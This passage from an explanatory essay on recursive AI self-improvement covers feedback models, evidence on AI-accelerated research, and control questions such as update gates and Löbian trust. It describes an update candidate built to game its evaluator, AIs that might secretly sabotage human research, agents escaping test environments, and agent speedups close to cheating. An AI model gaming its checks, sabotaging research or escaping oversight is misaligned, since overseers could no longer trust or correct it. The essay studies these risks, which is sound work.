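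Burtsev's own simulations are slightly more complicated, because the share of the gain that gets through starts at one half and rises as AI improves. With a potential gain of 3, amplification begins when *x* is about 0.11 and ends when it is about 0.30. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at *x* = 0.5, and superintelligence at *x* = 0.8. He assumes that reaching AGI would take 24 years without feedback.

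| Potential gain, *a* | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose these gains to illustrate different possibilities, so the dates aren't forecasts. With a gain of 3, amplification ends well before AGI, yet the wait between AGI and superintelligence still falls from 72 years to about 12. With a gain of 0.5, *R* never reaches 1, but feedback still makes superintelligence arrive about 22 years earlier. Feedback changes the time between AGI and superintelligence much more than the date of AGI. People could therefore predict roughly when AGI will arrive and still badly misjudge how long they will have before superintelligence.

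In this model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing *R*, unless it also changes the feedback. Rapid progress therefore doesn't show that improvements are amplifying one another. Improvements may also amplify one another for some time before anyone notices, because the effect is small when *R* is just above 1.

The delay between rounds limits how fast amplification can go. If *R* stays at 1.5 and each round takes six months, a small improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however much a company spends. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the rounds or raise *R*. This agrees with Ord's emphasis on generation time, although Burtsev treats progress as continuous with a delay rather than stepwise.

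### Several laboratories together

Companies also read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools, so an improvement at one company can speed up research at the others.

Suppose there are two similar laboratories, and each unit of improvement at one leads to a further 0.8 units there and 0.3 units at the other. If either laboratory worked alone, its improvements would shrink from 1 unit to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on. But if both start with an improvement of 1 unit, each gets 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 units in the next round, then 1.21, then 1.33, so together they pass the threshold for acceleration.

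Burtsev proves this more generally, using a matrix of each laboratory's effects on itself and on the others. Improvements amplify one another if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1, and in the example it is 1.1. In one simulation, three laboratories that share their advances freely take about 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, even though each starts below the threshold and they put less effort into research than in his other scenarios. Three laboratories that are more secretive take about 6.1 years, although one of them starts at the threshold.

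These numbers also depend on assumptions that Burtsev chose for illustration, and real companies keep many of their methods secret. But the result exposes a gap in safety rules that apply to one developer at a time, because every company could stay below a threshold for self-improvement while the industry as a whole passed it. OpenAI's thresholds, for example, concern what its own models can do for its own research.

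## Does the evidence suggest that those conditions hold?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put the available numbers into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They concluded that AI's feedback on its own development is probably still too weak to meet it, but is getting stronger. Some of their numbers are very rough, and changing one of them can reverse the conclusion.

### Where the 15% threshold comes from

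They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining models' scores on many benchmarks. One point is a small step. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Growth accelerates on its own if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}>1$$

The three terms are:

- **The return to research**, *g<sub>A</sub>*/*g<sub>R</sub>*. This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the ratio is 1.
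- **The effect of efficiency on capability**, ε<sub>*C*,*A*</sub>. In Epoch's data, doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency does the same, which makes this term about 6.5.
- **The effect of capability on research**, ε<sub>*R*,*C*</sub>. This is how much one more ECI point increases research effort, and nobody has measured it properly.

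If the other two terms are 1 and 6.5, the last term must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. So each extra point has to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, effort roughly doubles too. That is just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If each point adds more than that, the growth rate rises.

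### Where the 9% estimate comes from

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made programmers more productive at all. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had multiplied their output by four. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that output rose by an average of 9% per point, since sixteen increases of 9% compound to a fourfold increase. At 15% per point, output would have risen about ninefold.

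The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 survey of 130 employees described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The median employee claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The survey also asked about a different model from the one with the 16-point lead.

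Research needs chips as well as people, so the effect on total research effort should be smaller still. Suppose research effort grows with the cube root of labour, so that quadrupling labour multiplies effort by about 1.6. Each point then adds only about 3% to research effort.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose the first eight points made researchers 1.3 times as productive, and the rest of the gain came from the next eight. The recent gain would then be about 15% a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

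They also suggest a way to estimate the effect without a survey. If one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers, then its effect on research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running them, and nearly all of it if the 15% figure is right.

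No company publishes that share. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power used for running coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less, but it could have ended at almost any level. The 15% to 30% range is also weak, because it combines two older studies of different tasks and models.

### Estimates of the return to research

The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast efficiency grows. The table shows the threshold each estimate implies if research effort triples every year.

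| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 42% |
| Initial training, the largest models | 2.5-fold | 18% |
| Initial training, the figure in the calibration | 3-fold | 15% |
| All of AI development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 13% |
| All of AI development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 7% |

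With the tenfold estimate, a 9% gain per point would be enough for acceleration. But if research effort now grows tenfold a year because companies run many more agents, while efficiency still triples, the threshold rises to about 32%.

This return to research is the same as Eth and Davidson's *r*, which has to be above 1 for growth to accelerate once AI does all the research. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), a companion report by Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. Progress would slow down even after full automation if *r* were at the bottom of that range, and would accelerate sharply if it were at the top.

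The evidence is similarly split on whether thinking can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu used data on wages, chip prices and spending at four leading AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is above 1, researchers can get around a shortage of chips fairly well, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds them back however many of them there are. One version of their model gave 2.58. Another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, gave −0.10, effectively zero. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether small experiments are good enough, which their data can't settle.

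### AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

A more direct test gives AI agents a research problem that people have worked on for a long time. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard, on fixed hardware, as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR (2026) started agents from record 78, a training run of about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days on AI and computing power. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make gains, but these disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

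To compare agents with people, METR interviewed two of the contest's most successful participants. It estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would yield an improvement of about 4%.

METR then calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and people make equal progress. The agent is the better buy below that budget, and people are above it. The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

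| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Under the middle assumption, Opus 4.8 can match about 22 hours of a person's work, a small fraction of the roughly 1,650 hours people have put into the speedrun. Its maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup, and half of GPT-5.5's, came from changes worth keeping. Some of the other changes were close to cheating, such as stopping training as soon as a noisy score reached the target.

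The test probably understates what AI can do for research today. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* says METR didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. METR also says its setup used computing power inefficiently, though it doubts a better one would have produced much larger speedups. And the agents worked alone, while most real AI research combines people and agents.

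### Picking the low apples

Anthropic runs a similar test on its own models and gets a very different result. It asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

Differences in the starting code probably explain most of the gap between 52-fold and 1.5%, although Mythos Preview is also a different model from those METR tested. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and the speedrun's contestants had already been removing inefficiencies for almost two years.

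Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to a tree that a person and a robot are picking. The robot is quick and cheap but can reach only the low apples. If *s* is the share of apples within its reach, the share still on the tree is

$$s\,e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-s)\,e^{-r_Hx_H}$$

Here *x<sub>H</sub>* and *x<sub>A</sub>* are the amounts spent on human and AI effort, and *r<sub>H</sub>* and *r<sub>A</sub>* are how quickly each finds apples. AI spending appears only in the first term, so it doesn't help find the high apples.

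Suppose there are 100 apples and the robot can reach 40. Working alone, it picks those 40, and a second robot of the same height can't reach any of the rest. If people first pick half the apples at each height, the robot gets only 20, but 30 remain on the tree instead of 60. So an agent can beat the best human result so far without being able to replace the people who produced it. Each new model brings a jump in progress, and then people continue at their old pace.

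The examples that Cunningham and Shetty collect fit this fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. It found about 20 that worked, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11%. Karpathy confirmed that the improvements were real but said they were not groundbreaking research. The mathematician Terence Tao says that AI has been good at finding the easiest problems on a long list of unsolved ones, and that most of the list remains.

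However, this worry doesn't rule out an explosion, because the discoveries agents make can extend the next generation's reach. Cunningham and Shetty measure an agent's reach by the length of the tasks it can do. Growth becomes explosive if each doubling of that length helps produce more than one doubling in the next generation. That depends on how many useful discoveries lie just beyond the current agents' reach, which nobody knows and which can't be learned by testing one generation.

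### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. The companies choose what to measure, and outsiders can't check most of the underlying data.

| Company | What it reports about itself | Why this isn't a measure of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 | Some code matters much more than other code |
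| Anthropic | A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | It counts lines, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain |
| Anthropic | Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | It doesn't show how much faster the work went |
| OpenAI | Its agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work in mid-August 2026 | An agent's day may achieve much less than a person's |

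The 26% figure uses a six-level scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the top level, AI would find the problem, solve it and deploy the solution by itself. Anthropic says Claude does this in none of the areas it measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that such measurements have no standard method, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

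OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than ever before, but the company also had more chips to run them on.

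People still supply most of the judgement about what to work on. Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showing Claude the work up to that point and asking for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from November 2025. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude may be getting better at research judgement, but it is still well behind a researcher who is on the right track.

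Anthropic's overall assessment is more cautious than its individual figures suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August Risk Report that AI had significantly sped up its AI research but had not yet doubled its speed.

This is compatible with the survey. If AI makes two-thirds of the work four times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, the whole process goes twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into such a limit, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. But it counts against the 9% estimate. If research effort less than doubled over the same 16 ECI points, the average gain was below 4.5% a point, and the feedback was less than a third as strong as the calibration requires.

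### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad gave several reasons to doubt the singularity hypothesis before any of these figures existed. He argues that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence, and that the growth it requires would have to overcome several obstacles.

One obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that **ideas get harder to find**. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI software is similar, machines would have to do more and more research to maintain the same rate of progress.

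The NanoGPT speedrun gives mixed evidence on whether ideas get harder to find. METR found that the cost of the human work behind a 1% speedup stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which suggests that ideas weren't getting harder to find. But early in the contest, when people could copy techniques from elsewhere, a 1% speedup cost only about $200, compared with $2,500 later. The participants also said that good ideas were running out, and that better tools and intuition had made up for it so far. METR doubts that the cost would stay the same over a wider range.

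More importantly, the models of acceleration already include growing difficulty. We can't tell from chip-making before AI whether that difficulty outweighs the research effort that AI adds.

Another objection is that **bottlenecks** will hold growth back even if most inputs improve quickly. The evidence from 2026 supports this, at least for now. Both companies report that people still choose the direction of research, and Anthropic's reviewers can't keep up. But a bottleneck may be temporary. Anthropic has introduced an automated reviewer and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

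Thorstad also points to **physical limits**. Transistors can't shrink forever, and large numbers of chips need a lot of electricity. These limits make an explosion through hardware hard to believe, but they constrain software much less. By the simple measure mentioned earlier, software became 700 times more efficient in seven years. Software efficiency must have a limit too, but growth could accelerate for a long time before reaching it.

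The objection that exponential growth in computing power brings only linear gains in intelligence seems the weakest. The ECI does rise roughly linearly as computing power grows exponentially, but acceleration depends on how much each point helps research. If every point increased research effort by 20%, linear gains in the index would be more than enough.

Finally, Thorstad finds the **positive arguments** for an explosion weak. Bostrom, for instance, describes the speed of improvement as the effort applied to a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant while AI supplies more and more of the effort, growth explodes. But Thorstad thinks Bostrom gives too little reason to expect recalcitrance to stay low for long. This is a fair criticism of arguments from 2010 and 2014, which had hardly any data behind them.

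Since December 2025, good evidence has emerged for one necessary condition of an intelligence explosion. AI agents have improved on people's best results in AI research and do a growing share of the work at two leading companies. But nobody has shown that each round of improvement leads to a larger one, and the best available calibration suggests that it doesn't yet.

Faster progress in AI doesn't show it either. Anthropic says that the length of the tasks AI can complete now doubles about every four months, down from seven. But computing power, staff and spending also grew rapidly over the same period, which could explain the change.

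### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities about how far AI might automate AI research, what would follow and what governments should do. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the evidence above.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They generally agreed that AI systems would develop from assistants into autonomous developers, but disagreed about how soon this would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding or AI research for their own use. If they are right, outsiders may find it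 harder to tell whether the feedback is getting stronger.

The sample is small, and the researchers weren't randomly selected. The split between academics and company staff is also hard to interpret. People at the companies see unpublished results, but they may also have chosen to work there because they already expected rapid progress.

Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 that asked about the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that some AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. His forecast could be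 consistent with either of the others, because a system might build its successor without help and still not make progress three times as fast.

Some of the people closest to the research want action before the evidence is clearer. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that when OpenAI published its figures in September, Pachocki warned that accelerating progress was creating new dangers. He asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

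## Does the control problem depend on an intelligence explosion?

Slowing AI progress would give people more time to learn how to control advanced systems, but extra time helps only if there is a workable method to find. Whether any method people might realistically develop could control a system far more capable than themselves is a separate question from how long they have before somebody builds one. The evidence about self-improvement bears mostly on how long they have.

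| | People could find a method that works | No method that people could find would work |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Researchers can test methods on each generation and fix what fails | Research can reveal the problem, and people have time to agree not to build the system |
| **Fast progress** | Most of the research has to come first, so slowing down is very valuable | Only stopping helps, and people have little time to agree on it |

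An explosion would do the most damage if the control problem is solvable, because people could run out of time to solve a problem they would otherwise have solved. If no control method would work, a temporary pause only delays the trouble. Nobody knows whether one would work, so it makes sense to work on both control methods and ways to stop development.

### How self-improvement could add risk

Ord gives four reasons why self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. The first is that it would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it sped up safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond.

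Suppose that at today's pace superintelligence is ten years away and the necessary safety work would take five. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast and safety work three times as fast, superintelligence arrives in a year, but the safety work takes 20 months. If AI makes both ten times as fast, the safety work takes six months and is finished in time. So faster progress is less of a problem if safety work keeps up. AI can probably help researchers keep up more easily than it can help legislatures.

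Ord's second reason is that one misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every system after it. This requires AI to do much of the work of building its successors, but it doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because a misaligned system could pass on its goals just as well if each generation took three years.

Self-improvement could also produce larger jumps in capability between releases, leaving people no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. And it would widen the leader's advantage. If software efficiency doubles every year, a company with a three-month lead has software about 19% more efficient than its rival's. If efficiency doubles every month, the same lead makes the company's software eight times as efficient as its rival's.

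Ord says these reasons might justify restrictions, such as limits on how much capability can grow each month, pauses at set levels of capability, or bans on certain approaches. Limiting the speed of growth would help with most of the problems he lists, but it wouldn't stop a misaligned system from corrupting its successors. To prevent that, people would need to keep meaningful control over how each successor is built.

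### If there is no explosion

Thorstad argues that the best-known case for catastrophe, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, becomes much weaker without an intelligence explosion. Bostrom thought superintelligence would most likely emerge within days or, at a more moderate pace, within months or years. One project could then get so far ahead that its system became a "singleton", the only decision-maker at the global level.

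Without an intelligence explosion, people who still expect a catastrophe have more to explain. Rivals have time to compete with the leading system, and people have time to study it and react. A less powerful system may also be unable to destroy humanity even if it tried. Thorstad points out a growing consensus that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. If the danger is distant, today's safety research may be useless for the systems that eventually cause it.

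The last point looks weaker than it did in 2024, now that companies are dealing with agents that break out of their test environments. The other two are good reasons to think a catastrophe less likely, but they don't show that people could control a superintelligence. The usual argument for an uncontrollable system has four premises, and none of them is about speed.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, distinguishes two reasons people might become unable to supervise an AI's self-improvement, even if the AI tries to help them. The process might move too fast, or the judgements might be too complex. He compares the second problem to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk first, but another year to think wouldn't help it judge the move.

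Slow progress may still help with complexity, because people can use each generation of AI to help them understand the next. But the experiments on scalable oversight suggest that this works only if every step is reliable enough.

### Losing influence gradually

People might also lose control even if no single AI system escapes it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people to work in them, and that this reason disappears as AI replaces people.

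In the United States, about 60% of economic output has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, people will no longer earn those wages. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each company and government may see the danger and still automate, because those that don't will fall behind.

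Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich but have a shrinking share of economic power. In a more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Neither outcome requires a sudden jump in capability or an AI that seeks power. Making each system do what its developers intend isn't enough to prevent these outcomes, since a perfectly obedient system will help a company replace its staff if told to. Even if every system had a working off switch, using it might do too much harm for anyone to be willing to try.

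People could try to prevent this by voting, striking or passing laws. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario includes feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. He thinks it largely ignores political conflict and people's ability to change course. He adds that the expectation of advanced AI might itself cause a major upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

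This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth, unopposed decline. But resistance can fail, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, resisting gets harder as people become less necessary. A strike, for example, works because an employer needs its workers. So gradual change gives people time to act, but they may lose much of their power to do so if they wait.

### Certifying the next version

However fast AI progresses, someone or something has to decide whether each new version is better. In *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026), Moser, Frolov and colleagues study automated gates that decide whether to accept an update. They treat AI systems as programs and ask for a gate that always reaches a verdict, never accepts an update that isn't an improvement, and never rejects one that is.

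They prove that no gate can do this for every possible update. Suppose the current system fails at some task. Someone can write a candidate that first runs the gate on itself and then follows two rules:

- If the gate accepts the candidate, fail at the task.
- If the gate rejects the candidate, succeed at the task.

The candidate is bad if accepted and good if rejected, so the gate is wrong either way. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, but the candidate is also a simple model of a system that games its evaluator. Rice's theorem also rules out a gate that can correctly decide, for every possible successor, whether it will always behave as its predecessor's goals require.

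The second theorem also rules out a search program with an easier task, which is to return one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains any, without judging every candidate. This holds even if the program can read the code that generates the list. The list can begin with a candidate that fails if the program picks it and succeeds otherwise, followed only by copies of the current system. If the program picks the first candidate, it has picked a failure, and if it picks a copy or nothing, it has missed the only improvement.

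Making the gate random doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins and is wrong about any given candidate at most a third of the time. A program could run the gate on every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which can't exist. Hiding the gate's code makes the trick candidate harder to write, but a system that sees enough verdicts may learn to predict them.

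The theorems leave several practical options open:

- **Time limits.** If the gate tests a fixed number of candidates for a fixed number of steps each, it can find any improvement that shows up in those tests. The trick candidate fails because running the gate takes longer than the time it has.
- **Proofs.** The gate can accept only updates that come with a proof of improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a "Gödel machine", which rewrites its own code, works this way. Such a gate never accepts a bad update, but it misses infinitely many good ones.
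- **Human judgement.** The theorems cover only fully automated gates. This doesn't show that people would do better, but the proofs don't rule it out.

Time limits can also hide a loss of ability. Suppose a system can do ten tasks correctly, but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. An update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. The score rises to 1, while the number of tasks it can do falls to nine. After five such updates, the score is 5 and the system can do only five tasks, even though nobody has tried to cheat. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

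This gradual drift seems a more immediate worry than the trick candidate. Zhang and colleagues report that even the most advanced self-improving systems today depend on outside benchmarks and evaluation criteria that people design. When language models refine their own answers without such feedback, they usually stop improving after a few rounds. Real gates are therefore mostly limited tests, and a series of updates can pass them while making the system worse at whatever the tests don't measure.

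### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

A gate based on proofs runs into an older difficulty if a system has to trust its successor's proofs in general. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the action is good. It wants to build a more capable successor that also uses *T*. It can't check each of the successor's decisions in advance, because the successor will think of things that it can't. So it would like to prove that the successor's reasoning is always right, which means proving, for every statement *P*,

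$$\text{“}T\text{ proves }P\text{”}\rightarrow P$$

By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if a formal system *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" for some statement *P*, it can also prove *P* itself. If *T* could prove this for every statement, it could prove that 1 = 2, or that any action was good. An agent that could prove its own reasoning always right would therefore have inconsistent reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

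The agent could instead build a successor that uses a weaker formal system, which *T* can prove sound. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, and so on. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes constructions that avoid this decline, in which each agent in an infinite series can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of reasoning power. It also suggests letting the successor think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits.

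*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that agents that trust their successors without a reason tend to be consistent but put things off forever. For example, an agent that has to press a button at some point might trust the next day's version of itself to make sure this happens. It does the same every day, so it never presses the button. The solutions so far apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as ones that settle for any result above some threshold.

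The obstacle also goes beyond machines that write proofs. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they describe agents that can reason about their own reasoning. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

None of this prevents self-improvement in practice. Companies don't ask for a proof that a new model reasons correctly before they use it, and people trust colleagues based on their track record. The Löbian obstacle limits the strongest kind of assurance, so it would hold back a very cautious developer but not a careless one.

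### Would a system want to improve itself?

If a system can't be sure that its successor will share its goals, it may have a reason not to build one. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI would also apply to an AI.

Suppose developers reward a system for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal because bending earned the reward. It then uses the same reward to train a more capable successor, which discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but from the first system's point of view it wastes metal that should have been bent. The first system can't easily give the successor its own goal, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret. Retraining itself would be no safer than building a successor,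 because if its goals changed, Salib says, the new version wouldn't want to change them back.

Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which systems learn to recognise this risk, improve themselves and align their successors. He rates three of the six possible orders as the most dangerous. In those three, systems learn alignment before they notice the risk, so they never have a reason to pause. But he thinks this would be likely only if alignment were easy, in which case people could probably solve it too. He expects systems to recognise the risk first, then learn to improve themselves, and then learn alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability until someone solves alignment, "at least if AIs have their way".

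AIs that don't want to improve themselves may not be able to prevent further progress. Salib accepts that people could keep building more capable systems themselves, or use narrow AI tools that have no goals to protect. A system could also run on faster hardware, which he considers a fairly low-risk way to improve. He suggests that several AIs might cooperate to hold back progress, even by secretly sabotaging human research. That might prevent an intelligence explosion, but people would already have lost control of those AIs.

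*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It) takes the opposite view, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Which consideration is stronger depends partly on how likely a successor is to keep the system's goals. Suppose a system expects to achieve 10 units of whatever it values without a successor, while a successor would achieve 100 if it kept the same goals and nothing if it didn't. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance of keeping the goals is above 10%. That threshold is lower if the developers plan to switch the system off next month, because the system would then achieve less on its own.

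Salib also assumes that a system has stable goals and protects them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident adopted goals from one another, so this assumption may not hold for current systems. He notes that GPT-4 could already explain why one AI should fear a more capable one, yet later models do a growing share of building their successors when companies tell them to. These models aren't generally at human level, so this doesn't refute his prediction, but it would be unwise to rely on AI systems to hold themselves back.

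### Deciding whether to start

In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to making sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks that the members disagreed so widely because they were imagining different outcomes:

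1. A much stronger version of today's AI that still works mainly through computers.
2. AI that acts directly in the physical world, for example by running factories that build robots, but still reasons in ways that people can follow.
3. AI that understands the world in ways that people can't follow at all.

Better cybersecurity would help with the first but do little about the third. Conitzer isn't sure that anyone has thought hard about which to expect. He also doubts that automating alignment research would solve the problem, because whoever builds the automated researcher is doing the last piece of human alignment work and has to get it right without knowing what the researcher will face.

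He then uses a simple game to show why companies or countries might start self-improvement anyway. Each of two players gains 1 by starting, and starting causes expected damage *r* to both. In one version, the damage doubles if both start. In the other, it stays at *r*, as it would if self-improvement either always ended in disaster or never did.

| Expected damage | If the damage adds up | If it doesn't |
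|---|---|---|
| *r* below 1/2 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| *r* between 1/2 and 1 | Both start, and both lose | Both start, and both gain |
| *r* above 1 | Neither starts | Both start or neither does, depending on what each expects |

The middle case in the first column is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither started. An agreement to wait would need enforcement, because each player would gain by breaking it.

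Conitzer compares the bottom case in the second column to two neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights a candle, the other might as well do the same, since a second candle won't change whether the house burns down. But neither would want to go first. If AI companies are in this position, an agreement to wait is much easier to keep, because breaking it would hurt whoever broke it. Each would mainly need good evidence that the other hadn't started.
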